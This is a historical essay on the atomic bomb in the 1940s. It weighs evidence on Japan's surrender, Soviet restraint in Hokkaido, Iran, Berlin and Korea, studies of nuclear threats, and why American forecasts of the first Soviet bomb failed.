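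For Germany to build a bomb, somebody would also have had to work out how one functions and persuade the government to pay for it. To study plutonium, the scientists would have needed a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and the only realistic choices were captured machines in Paris and Copenhagen. Germany produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while the American pilot reactor for plutonium held about 100 tonnes. Germany would also have needed far more heavy water. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at such low power that it would have taken more than seventy years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

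The reactors and the plants for extracting plutonium would probably have had to be built underground, and concentration-camp prisoners would probably have done much of the work. About 20,000 prisoners and forced labourers died in the V-2 programme. Germany had one possible advantage in its experience with shaped explosives, which might have helped with the crushing mechanism a plutonium bomb needs.

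The greatest obstacle to a German bomb was that the government had no reason to start early enough. In the summer of 1940 it had just defeated France, expected a short war, and did not think it needed a new weapon to win. By the time its position was desperate enough to justify such a large gamble, it was at least a year too late to begin. Germany could therefore have built a bomb before the Allies only if Hitler's government had prepared for a long war in 1940.

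## What the bomb achieved against Japan and the Soviet Union, 1945–1950

Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, so the United States used it only against Japan. For the next five years, American leaders hoped the bomb would also restrain the Soviet Union and perhaps win concessions. Claims about what the bomb achieved rest on a few episodes, and in almost all of them, something else that happened at about the same time could explain the result.

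### Japan's surrender

By the summer of 1945 American bombers had burned sixty-six Japanese cities, and a naval blockade was cutting off food. But the six men who had to agree on any surrender, known as the Big Six, were not ready to give up. They were the prime minister, the foreign minister and the four heads of the army and navy. They planned to inflict such heavy losses on the first American landing that Washington would offer better terms, and they hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral in the Pacific war, would mediate.

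The first bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria, the part of north-east China that Japan controlled, and a few hours later the second bomb hit Nagasaki. That night Emperor Hirohito told his divided advisers to accept the Allied terms on condition that he kept his powers. The Allies would not promise that, but he accepted their terms on 14 August.

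*The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) argues that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. Japanese policy stayed the same for three days after Hiroshima. On 7 August the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press again for an answer about mediation. The Big Six did not meet until the morning of 9 August, after they had heard about the invasion of Manchuria. The invasion ended any hope of mediation and ruined a military plan that had assumed Soviet neutrality. It also gave Japan's leaders a reason to surrender quickly. On 13 August the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, warned that if they delayed past that day, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands, as well as Manchuria and Korea. Hasegawa thinks the Nagasaki bomb made almost no difference, because the news reached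 the Big Six in the middle of their meeting and changed nobody's position.

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), the historian Richard Frank ranks the atomic bombs first among the causes of Japan's surrender. The cabinet never agreed by itself to terms the Allies would accept, so the surrender depended on the emperor. On the night Hirohito explained his decision, he cited unrest at home, poor preparations against an invasion, and the destruction caused by atomic and conventional bombing. Frank finds no record that he mentioned the Soviet Union. The army's leaders wanted to fight on even after the Soviet attack, and their chief of staff told the emperor that the attack was unfavourable but did not invalidate their plan. Sadao Asada, a Japanese historian who shares Frank's view, adds in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada* that the army had some warning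 of the Soviet attack because it had watched troops gathering on the Manchurian border, but the bomb came as a complete shock.

Both sides rely on weak evidence at important points. Hasegawa traces the emperor's remark about the atomic bomb to a single account by an officer who was not in the room. But his own point about the delay is weaker than it looks. Suzuki's cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, recalled that on the evening of 8 August Suzuki told him to call a Big Six meeting for the next day to discuss ending the war. A physicist had just reported on the Hiroshima bomb, and Tokyo did not yet know of the Soviet attack. So the bomb had already prompted a meeting, even if the invasion made it far more urgent.

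Japanese officials destroyed many of their records before the occupation began, so historians rely heavily on what surviving officials said later. Many of these officials wanted to protect the emperor, and some gave different answers at different times. Sakomizu told Allied interrogators that Japan could have ended the war without the Soviet declaration of war, but in his memoirs he wrote that when he heard of it, he felt the ground collapsing under him.

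Hirohito also gave two explanations for surrendering. His public broadcast on 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet Union, and his message to the armed forces two days later did the reverse. Frank explains the difference well. Ending the war required the emperor to decide on surrender and the armed forces to obey him, and two of the three main overseas commands at first announced that they would not. An army scattered across China had little to fear from an atomic bomb but much to fear from a Soviet invasion. In Frank's account, the bombs led the emperor to surrender, and the invasion helped make his generals comply.

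Hasegawa believes that Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have ended the war before 1 November, when the Americans planned to invade, and that the two bombs alone would not have. Barton Bernstein agrees that Japan would likely have surrendered before November without the bombs. Hasegawa's claim about the bombs alone is harder to support, because the United States expected to have seven more by 1 November, and he admits he does not know what effect they would have had.

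If Hasegawa is right about when Japan would have surrendered without the bombs, they did not save the Americans from an invasion and shortened the war by at most about eleven weeks. That could still have saved many lives. Frank estimates that the war killed 3,000 to 4,500 people a day in China, or about 230,000 to 350,000 over eleven weeks, and that the two bombs killed 100,000 to 200,000. His daily figure is an average over many years of war, however, and the rate in August 1945 may have been quite different.

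### The landing on Hokkaido

The Soviet advance continued after the emperor's broadcast. On 16 August Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops take the Japanese surrender in the northern half of Hokkaido. Radchenko's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* describes the plan that Stalin's Pacific fleet commander had drawn up for a landing on 24 August. Two regiments would go ashore at five in the morning, a larger force would follow two hours later, and within days two divisions would cut the island in half.

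Truman refused. According to a summary of his reply in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he agreed that the Soviet Union could have the Kuril Islands, the chain running north-east from Hokkaido, but insisted that Japanese forces everywhere in Japan proper surrender to the Americans. Stalin did not give up at once. On 20 August the Soviet General Staff ordered its forces to prepare the landing but to begin only on Stalin's instruction (Antonov, 1945, *Order by Aleksei Antonov to Aleksandr Vasilevsky*). On 22 August Vasilevsky told the navy to hold off until it received special instructions (Vasilevsky, 1945, *Order by Aleksandr Vasilevsky to Nikolai Kuznetsov and Ivan Yumashev*). He kept moving an army corps to Sakhalin, the island from which the landing would have started, so at that point the operation was only postponed. Five days later the Soviet command banned all ships and aircraft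 from going near Hokkaido.

Sixteen days after Hiroshima, Stalin called off a landing on Hokkaido because Truman had objected, though it would probably have succeeded. The timing suggests that Stalin was afraid of the bomb. Radchenko argues instead that he did not want to risk the concessions he had won at Yalta in February 1945, when Roosevelt and Churchill promised him southern Sakhalin and the Kurils but not Hokkaido, and that he still hoped to manage the post-war world in partnership with the Americans. Radchenko also doubts that the bomb impressed Stalin much as a weapon. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish Communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies decided wars, not atomic bombs.

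That remark is weak evidence, since Stalin had good reason to reassure a nervous ally, and he told his own scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. But Radchenko's account of Yalta is persuasive because it explains, as fear of the bomb alone would not, why Stalin gave way over Hokkaido and then stood firm a few weeks later at the London meeting, where he was defending countries he already controlled.

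The bomb may have affected Truman more than Stalin. Only months earlier, the War Department had considered letting Soviet troops occupy Hokkaido and even part of Honshu, Japan's largest island. Radchenko thinks Hiroshima gave Truman the confidence to refuse them Hokkaido. If so, the bomb helped prevent a Soviet occupation there, whether or not it frightened Stalin. Frank also credits the Japanese troops on Sakhalin, whose resistance delayed the Soviet advance.

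### Eastern Europe

The bomb achieved least in Eastern Europe, where Byrnes had most wanted to use it as diplomatic leverage. One early sign of success came in late August 1945, when the Soviet-backed government of Bulgaria, after American and British protests, postponed an election that its opponents expected it to rig. But it held the election in November, and the Communist-led coalition won easily. By the spring of 1948 Communists controlled Bulgaria, Romania, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and in most of these countries they had consolidated their power while only the United States had atomic bombs.

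Soviet troops did leave some places, including Czechoslovakia at the end of 1945, when American troops also left. But Stalin did not give up political control of any country in the region because of American pressure, and there is little sign that the bomb slowed him down.

The United States never made a serious atomic threat for Stalin to defy. Nobody would have believed that Truman would destroy Moscow over the membership of the Romanian cabinet. Stalin also had an army on the spot, and he cared much more about who governed Romania than Americans did. Radchenko records that some time after the London meeting, Stalin said the Soviet side could achieve nothing serious if it gave in to intimidation. He could take that line because the intimidation was so vague. The United States gained very little in Eastern Europe by merely possessing the bomb, but that is not evidence of what an ultimatum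 would have done.

### The missing ultimatum over Iran

Many people have believed that Truman delivered such an ultimatum over Iran. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country in 1941 and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. The Soviet troops stayed in the north, where Moscow was supporting a breakaway government in the province of Azerbaijan. Iran complained to the United Nations, with American support. In late March Moscow announced that it would withdraw, and the last troops left in May.

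In April 1952, while defending his seizure of the steel industry at a press conference, Truman said that in 1945 he had sent the head of the Soviet Union an ultimatum to get out of Persia (Truman Library, 1952). The crisis was in 1946. Later that day a White House spokesman explained that Truman had used "ultimatum" in a layman's sense and meant American diplomacy, including at the United Nations (quoted in the blog post *Did Truman threaten a nuclear strike if the Soviet Union didn't withdraw*, 2018). Gasanly, in *Iranian Azerbaijan*, adds that when reporters asked for the document, Truman admitted there had been no ultimatum.

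The story of Truman's ultimatum over Iran grew anyway. In January 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, Senator Henry Jackson said Truman had told him about summoning Gromyko, then the Soviet ambassador, and giving him forty-eight hours to get Soviet troops out of Iran or the United States would drop the bomb. In Jackson's version, reported in TIME's *Good Old Days*, the troops moved within twenty-four hours. The withdrawal actually took weeks. Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, had already concluded that Truman created a myth and that scholars kept it alive. Official American historians searched State and Defense Department files for the ultimatum and did not find it.

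Stalin had simpler reasons to leave Iran. The Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had offered him an oil concession, and the dispute at the United Nations was embarrassing. When Iran's parliament later rejected the concession, Stalin lost what he had bargained for but still did not send his troops back. He may have had the bomb in mind, but he may equally have decided that Iranian oil was not worth a quarrel with Britain and the United States.

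### Berlin

The Berlin crisis was the only direct confrontation between American and Soviet forces during the monopoly. It began as a dispute over Germany as a whole. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to set up a West German government, and then announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin feared that a rebuilt western Germany would join an alliance against him. On 24 June his forces cut the last road, rail and water links to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. He hoped the Western powers would either reopen the question of Germany's future or leave the city.

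Avey points out in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that the Berlin blockade is puzzling if one expects a monopoly to prevent challenges. The Soviet bomb was little more than a year away, and Stalin could have waited for it, but by then a West German state would have existed. The monopoly did not deter him from a challenge that he thought urgent.

On 15 July Washington announced that it was sending sixty B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. None of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and no bombs went with them. Soviet intelligence probably knew this. Many accounts still treat the move as an atomic threat, but American officials made little effort to exploit it, and the blockade lasted another ten months. That October Truman refused to increase the defence budget because, as Battle describes, he feared that appearing to rearm would provoke the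 Soviets into war.

Avey sees the bomb's influence in the steps Stalin chose not to take during the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces could have stopped the American and British airlift without firing a shot by jamming its radar. Instead, Soviet officers helped the airlift by continuing to work with Western officers at the centre that managed air traffic into Berlin. Food, coal and other goods also kept reaching the western sectors from the Soviet zone, and in October an American intelligence office reported that this trade still met the vast majority of the sectors' needs. Soviet forces in Germany made no preparations for a wider war. As a precaution against atomic attack, the Politburo approved new anti-aircraft defences, mainly around Moscow, on 30 June, before any B-29s had arrived in Britain.

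Some of Stalin's restraint had causes other than fear of war. At first officials on both sides doubted that an airlift could supply the city, so he had little reason to interfere with it. His own zone also benefited from trade with the western sectors, and he could not easily have sealed them off. But by early 1949 the airlift was clearly working, and he still left it alone. In May he lifted the blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, which did not stop the creation of West Germany. The best explanation for his restraint by then is that he was unwilling to risk a war with the United States.

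It is harder to say how much of that fear concerned the bomb. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. War with the United States would have been frightening enough without it, since American factories had supplied much of the Allied war effort only a few years earlier. The bomb very probably made the prospect worse, because the Americans could destroy Soviet cities and the Soviet Union could not do the same to theirs.

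### Korea

Stalin appeared to become bolder after the monopoly ended, as he should have if it had been holding him back. Ten months after the Soviet test, North Korea invaded the South with his approval.

The order of events complicates the claim that the Soviet atomic test led Stalin to approve the attack on South Korea. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked for permission to attack in 1949, and the Soviet Politburo turned him down on 24 September, less than four weeks after the test. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950 and gave his approval when Kim visited Moscow in April, provided that Mao Zedong also agreed. Between the refusal and the approval, the Communists won the civil war in China, Mao made an alliance with Moscow, and Acheson, now Secretary of State, publicly left South Korea outside the line that American forces would automatically defend. The last American combat troops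 had already left the country in June 1949.

According to a Soviet summary of the April talks quoted by the historian Kathryn Weathersby, Stalin said that the Chinese victory and the alliance had helped improve the situation. He also said that Americans were inclined not to interfere, and that the Soviet bomb had strengthened this inclination. The Soviet bomb therefore seems to have been one of his reasons, but his refusal in September shows that it was not enough by itself.

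Radchenko's account of 1945 may also explain the change. Stalin respected the Yalta agreement over Hokkaido because he still wanted to cooperate with Washington. By January 1950, when he dismissed the agreement with "To hell with it!", he had given up on cooperation and so had less to lose by approving an attack.

Stalin remained careful even after the American monopoly ended. He had only a few bombs and no good way to reach American cities. He warned Kim that Soviet troops would not rescue him if the attack failed, and when Soviet pilots later joined the war, they flew in disguise. He was willing to let others risk fighting the Americans, but he still avoided an open war himself. The end of the monopoly therefore changed his behavior less than one might expect. The much larger American arsenal also did not deter China, which had no bomb, from entering the war in autumn 1950.

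### What the monopoly deterred

Avey and David Holloway reach similar conclusions about the monopoly. Holloway thinks it probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, because Stalin feared starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. Holloway's view fits most of the record. Stalin was obstinate in negotiations, as in London, but backed away when he faced American forces. Avey warns against treating obstinacy as a willingness to fight.

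There is good evidence that Soviet leaders privately took the bomb seriously. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff had "their heads in their hands" at the thought of ten or fifteen bombs falling on major cities. After the Soviet test, Stalin said that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tried their own bomb on the Soviet Union. He had also said in 1949 that the United States was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel an attack. The two remarks are compatible, because Stalin did not expect an unprovoked American attack but thought the Americans would use the bomb if a war began for some other reason.

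The political scientist John Mueller doubts that the bomb deterred the Soviet Union. *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) argues that Soviet leaders had no plan to conquer Western Europe and expected Communism to spread mainly through revolution. They had also just survived the most destructive war in their history, and they knew that the United States could outproduce them in another. Mueller compares a conventional world war to jumping from a fifth-floor window and a nuclear one to jumping from the fiftieth floor, which is worse, though a person who values his life would avoid both.

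Much of the evidence supports him. The Soviet army in Germany had no orders to prepare an attack in 1948, and most senior American officials did not expect a deliberate one. Stalin told the French and Italian Communists to work within coalition governments until 1947. Some of Stalin's caution predates the bomb. When British troops fought Communist-led forces in Athens in December 1944, he stayed out, having agreed with Churchill that Greece was Britain's concern. It would be a mistake to credit the monopoly with his similar restraint there after 1945.

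Mueller's argument is less convincing about smaller risks. A leader who does not intend to start a world war may still take steps that could lead to one, such as buzzing transport aircraft, and how far he goes depends partly on how bad he thinks the war would be. Berlin was a dispute of this kind, so it is the best case for the bomb having had an effect. Even there, Soviet air defences show only that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb in a war, not that he would have behaved differently without it.

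Avey's book also compares several confrontations beyond the Soviet case in which a country without nuclear weapons challenged one that had them, including China against the United States and Egypt against Israel. He argues that these challengers try to keep the dispute small enough that nuclear weapons would be of little use to their opponent. A country with a strong conventional army has to be especially careful, because a nuclear power would be most tempted to use the weapons against that kind of enemy. This fits Stalin's behaviour over Berlin. But deterrence works best when no confrontation happens, which leaves historians very little evidence. Avey chose confrontations that took place, and he could not study the ones that leaders considered and abandoned.

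Churchill's claim that only the bomb had saved Europe from Communist rule therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The monopoly probably made Stalin somewhat more careful in disputes he had already begun or was considering, but nobody has shown that it stopped an invasion.

### What it could compel

The evidence for compellence is weaker still. There is no clear case between 1945 and 1949 of the Soviet Union giving up something it held because of the American bomb. Iran comes closest, but Truman never sent the ultimatum he later claimed to have sent. In Berlin, the airlift defeated the blockade, and the supposed atomic signal of sending B-29 bombers to Britain had no visible effect.

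A few crises provide little evidence, so some political scientists have looked for patterns in larger samples. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published the best-known study, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, in 2013. They examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one country demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The success rates usually quoted from the study are about 20 per cent for countries with nuclear weapons and about 32 per cent for those without. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no evidence that nuclear weapons made threats more likely to succeed.

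Their explanation is that threats work best when the country making them could take what it wants by force, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons rarely make either possible. Bombing Moscow would not have put a different government in Bucharest, and it would have started a war in which Western Europe was likely to fall.

The raw percentages can mislead, however, because of a selection effect, since countries choose when to make threats. Suppose a country without the bomb makes a threat in each of a hundred disputes and succeeds in forty, a success rate of 40 per cent. Now suppose it has the bomb, and forty opponents give way before it threatens them. It makes threats in the other sixty disputes, and ten of those opponents yield. Its threats now succeed only about 17 per cent of the time, although it has got its way in fifty disputes instead of forty. The numbers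 are invented, but they show how a useful weapon could appear to make threats less effective.

Selection can also make threats look more effective than they would be if every government used them, because a government may threaten only when it expects to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection statistically and still found no advantage for nuclear powers. Such corrections depend on assumptions about disputes in which nobody made a threat, and these are the disputes we know least about. Their study is good evidence that nuclear powers cannot easily bully others with explicit demands, but it does not rule out quieter concessions.

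It is also only loosely about the monopoly. Most of the threats came before 1945 or after 1949, and a threat counts as coming from a nuclear power even if its leaders never mentioned the bomb. Still, many of the threatened countries had no nuclear weapons, just as the Soviet Union had none in 1948.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more encouraging result for nuclear powers the same year in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He examined twenty crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. They gave him fifty-two observations, because some crises involved several countries and he counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. The side with more warheads got what it wanted a little over half the time, compared with about 15 per cent for the side with fewer. He argues that leaders in these crises compete in their willingness to risk a nuclear war.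 The side with the larger arsenal would probably suffer less in one, so its leaders can accept a greater risk.

Kroenig's sample of twenty crises is small, and the United States was often the stronger side for reasons other than its warheads. But the main difficulty in applying his result to the 1940s is that he studied nuclear superiority, not monopoly. He included only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which excludes everything before August 1949, including the Iran crisis and the Berlin blockade.

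Kroenig's data do not show that having the only bombs helps a country more than having the larger arsenal, because in his crises each side could threaten the other with nuclear weapons. The sides differed in how much damage each would suffer. In 1948 the United States could have bombed Soviet cities without fear of atomic retaliation, but the Soviet Union could have responded by occupying France. The American advantage depended on how Truman weighed the safety of his allies against his demands on Stalin, which cannot be measured by counting warheads.

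## Why the monopoly lasted only four years

The American monopoly ended sooner than almost anyone in Washington expected. On 20 September 1949, a CIA paper gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The paper repeated a joint estimate that other agencies had accepted and that had changed little since 1946, though Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, blames the paper on analysts who had lost touch with scientific intelligence.

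### What the forecasters assumed

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of the forecasts Americans made during the monopoly. The table includes most of the important ones, with dates calculated from when each person spoke or wrote.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | autumn 1945 | spring 1948 |
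| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves's estimate was the furthest off, although he knew more about making bombs than anyone else. In September 1945 he thought that the Soviets, with a major effort, would need three years for the science and five for the industry. By November he was telling the Senate that they would probably need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and the American companies that had built his plants encouraged it. War on the Rocks describes a Union Carbide executive telling officials in 1945 that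 the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, half of that time to develop the barriers that separate the uranium. That may have been a fair estimate for a diffusion plant, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and did not need one.

Groves also had a reason he could not give in public. He had secretly bought up nearly all the uranium that anyone knew about.

Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were. They also thought the science was the hard part to keep secret and the engineering a detail. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, explains that the scientists and Groves had different ideas of what secrecy was for. The scientists judged it by whether it could preserve the monopoly permanently, and concluded that it could not, because anyone can study nature. Groves wanted secrecy to make a rival spend more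 time and money. He thought a country starting from scratch would struggle to reinvent the many practical techniques his contractors had learned.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait for the Soviet bomb, and that the shorter forecasts were more accurate. The obstacles Groves listed, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most, so the physicists' better forecasts don't mean they understood the problem better. Groves was wrong because he considered what the Soviet economy could manage in normal circumstances, when Stalin was prepared to deprive everything else of resources to get the bomb.

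Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book, credits the Air Force with the one correct official forecast. The Air Force would have carried the bombs in a war, so it benefited from a short forecast, just as the Navy benefited from a long one. But in July 1949 the Air Force's own intelligence directorate issued the joint estimate, which still gave mid-1953 as the date for a Soviet bomb.

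The CIA's analysts came closer than their published dates suggest. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, quotes a June 1947 report in which they supposed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi's team had started in Chicago in December 1942. If the Soviets then took as long as the Americans had to finish the work, they would have a bomb in January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. With that date, the same calculation gives the second week of August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. But the analysts treated January 1950 as the earliest conceivable date, and over the next year they settled on a probable date more than three years after that.

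### Why a nearly correct forecast did not help

Some of these forecasts were off by only a year or two, yet Gordin says the test surprised even the people who made them. One reason is that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the danger never seemed to get any closer. Few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. The agreement on five years was also reassuring, although people had reached the number by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning. Those who relied on secret information could not show it to anyone without the right clearance, so nobody could prove that one forecast was better than another.

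In October 1949, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible. The chairman of the committee then read out the date the agency had thought most probable, which was mid-1953.

The United States might easily have missed the test. Its system for detecting foreign explosions had been running routinely only since the spring. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The Soviet government had meant to keep the test quiet because it feared the Americans would speed up their own programme. Without that flight or another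 like it, American officials could have kept planning as if they still had a monopoly.

### From a small laboratory to a test

Gordin said in his Carnegie Council talk that the Soviet Union began work on a bomb in 1940, again in 1943 and in earnest in 1945. When Kurchatov took charge in 1943, he had a small staff and many stolen British and American secrets. He could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work (Carnegie Corporation of New York). The team could not build a reactor because it had too little heavy water for one kind and too little uranium for the other (New York Review of Books).

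The spies were well placed. The Independent names John Cairncross, Donald Maclean and Alan Nunn May as well as Klaus Fuchs, the German refugee who worked at Los Alamos. Ted Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from Los Alamos. Groves's security officers tapped telephones and opened letters there but never caught a spy. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only seventy years later. They do not yet know exactly what he gave away.

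Gordin estimates that Soviet spies obtained about a thousand pages of useful material. The most important information, which both Fuchs and Hall supplied, was that plutonium will not work in a gun-type bomb and has to be compressed by explosives. The Americans had discovered this in 1944, after much work on a plutonium gun, and had to reorganise Los Alamos around the new design.

In his talk, Gordin said that the spies had conveyed only the basic idea of this design, with no formulas. That is hard to reconcile with the documents that Russian intelligence released after 1991. One of them specifies the form and density of the plutonium in the bomb, and The New York Review of Books says it is equally exact about the rest. Nuclear Weapon Archive says the document helped the Soviet Union build an exact copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The site also suggests that the intelligence service released the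 papers to repair its reputation, which would have given it a reason to choose impressive ones. Gordin's claim about the factories is better supported, since the stolen papers did not show how large the factories had to be.

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained in outline how the Americans had made uranium-235 and plutonium. Groves allowed its publication because he expected the broad picture to leak anyway and wanted to mark the limit of what his staff could say. The Soviets translated it and distributed it widely. Their careful translation kept a sentence that American officials had cut from the second edition, about a problem that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors.

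Stalin ordered the crash programme that same month. Soviet teams were already collecting German uranium and specialists. The most useful specialist was probably Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German project. He knew how to purify uranium in bulk, and in 1946 the Soviets needed that far more than they needed another theorist. That year a visiting German physicist found Riehl's team purifying uranium on a production scale at Elektrostal, east of Moscow. Heisenberg had been nowhere near building a bomb, but Steury thinks he had been on the verge of it and that American analysts should therefore have recognised how much German specialists could offer.

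The experimental reactor in Moscow started that December and proved that Soviet scientists could sustain a chain reaction. A much larger reactor in the Urals began producing plutonium in June 1948. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, mentions start-up problems there and at the uranium enrichment plant. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, trouble with the reactor delayed the test by eighteen months. The scientists had hoped to have a bomb in two and a half years, so a delay of that length is plausible.

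The Soviet Union exploded its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. It did not test a design of its own until 24 September 1951 (American Institute of Physics, 1996).

### How much time each advantage saved

Four things helped the Soviet Union catch up: proof that a bomb was possible, stolen designs, published information, and its own ability to build an industry. There is no reliable estimate of how much time each one saved, and the savings overlap.

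Steury calls the certainty that a bomb could work an "incalculable" advantage, but the history of the two programmes gives some idea of its size. The American government took nearly three years to go from its first uranium committee to a full commitment. Stalin took about two and a half years to commit fully after restarting his programme. A reasonable guess is therefore that this certainty would save a government one to three years, mostly by ending its hesitation. Stalin had excellent espionage but still hesitated until the bombing of Hiroshima.

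Stolen designs are usually estimated to have saved the Soviets one or two years. Burr gives that range, citing Holloway, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved, because the Soviets did not trust what they had stolen and repeated all the work themselves. Beria showed the material only to the heads of large laboratories and their deputies, and set up parallel groups to check it. Many Soviet physicists did not learn how much their country had stolen until the late 1980s. Gordin thinks the Soviets would have taken "not much longer" to build the bomb without spies.

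A bomb needs both a design and plutonium, so the first test has to wait for whichever is ready last. Suppose the plutonium takes 48 months and the design takes 60, or 42 with stolen plans. The plans then save 18 months of design work but bring the test forward by only 12. The Soviets were probably in a similar position. They knew the American design by 1945 but still took almost exactly as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a first explosion, because they had to wait for the plutonium.

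The argument that the Soviets saved at least a year rests on the mistakes they avoided. They did not have to discover for themselves that a plutonium gun fails, and The New York Review of Books judged that what they learned about plutonium as a metal saved them months of trial and error. The two years between the copied bomb and the first Soviet design fit the upper end of the usual range, but only loosely, because the later bomb was an improvement and was less urgent. The best estimate seems to be about a year, and the evidence supports two years at most.

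The Smyth Report was supposed to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out in one or two years, which limited how much time it could save the Soviets. Their spies had already given them much of it, so the additional saving was probably less than a year. But Beria could give a published book to every engineer and factory manager, which he could not do with secret papers. Gordin thinks open sources supplied most of what the programme needed to know about which plants to build and in what order.

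The forecast was furthest off about Soviet industry. Groves's first estimate comes to eight years if the engineering had to follow the science, and the Soviets took four. If spies and publications account for one or two years of the difference, Soviet industry accounts for the other two or three. This calculation is rough because it assumes Groves was right about what a normal country could do. One component is better supported, since Ord cites Kurchatov's own judgement that captured German uranium brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year.

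Building the bomb so quickly caused terrible suffering. Beria's police ran special labour camps for the project, and The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* says they filled them largely with people returning from German captivity. A summary of Holloway's findings in Kirkus Reviews refers to hundreds of thousands of prisoners in the uranium mines and elsewhere. Groves had assumed that a poor country could not afford the bomb, but Stalin could force people to work on it.

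### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

Besides keeping the work secret, Groves set out to control the raw material, through a survey of the world's deposits and an Anglo-American body called the Combined Development Trust. By the end of the war he had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. Ord gives a lower figure, about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. From April 1946, export controls also covered equipment that the Soviets might use to process uranium.

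The policy did slow the Soviets down. The best American-controlled ore was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore that contained 1 or 2 per cent. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of their programme. If one captured German stock saved the Soviets a year, being able to buy Congolese ore freely would presumably have saved them at least as much.

The Trust failed to preserve the monopoly because it could buy only deposits that somebody had found. Before 1939, uranium was useful mainly as a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining it in the Urals. Marginal Revolution reports that 40 per cent of the world's known reserves lay inside the Soviet Union, but that figure can be true only if it includes deposits discovered later. The Red Army's advance had also given Stalin access to the Czech mines that had supplied Germany. Poor ore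 takes more labour to dig and process, but Stalin had enough workers to use it.

The policy had another drawback that nobody seems to have foreseen. Americans believed they had cornered the market, so they dismissed good evidence that the Soviets were succeeding. Late in 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January it was shipping thirty tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. No other industry needed so much calcium that pure, and shipping papers later showed it going to Riehl's plant at Elektrostal.

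Analysts calculated that this was enough to make sixty tons of uranium metal a month, and that the Soviets appeared to be building two large plutonium reactors. But their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, based on prewar geological surveys, was too low to support such a programme. They trusted the surveys and decided that the programme was going badly, when they could have concluded that the surveys were out of date. In the summer of 1948 new information suggested that the reserves were larger, but six months later the CIA still thought it had too little evidence to revise its forecast.

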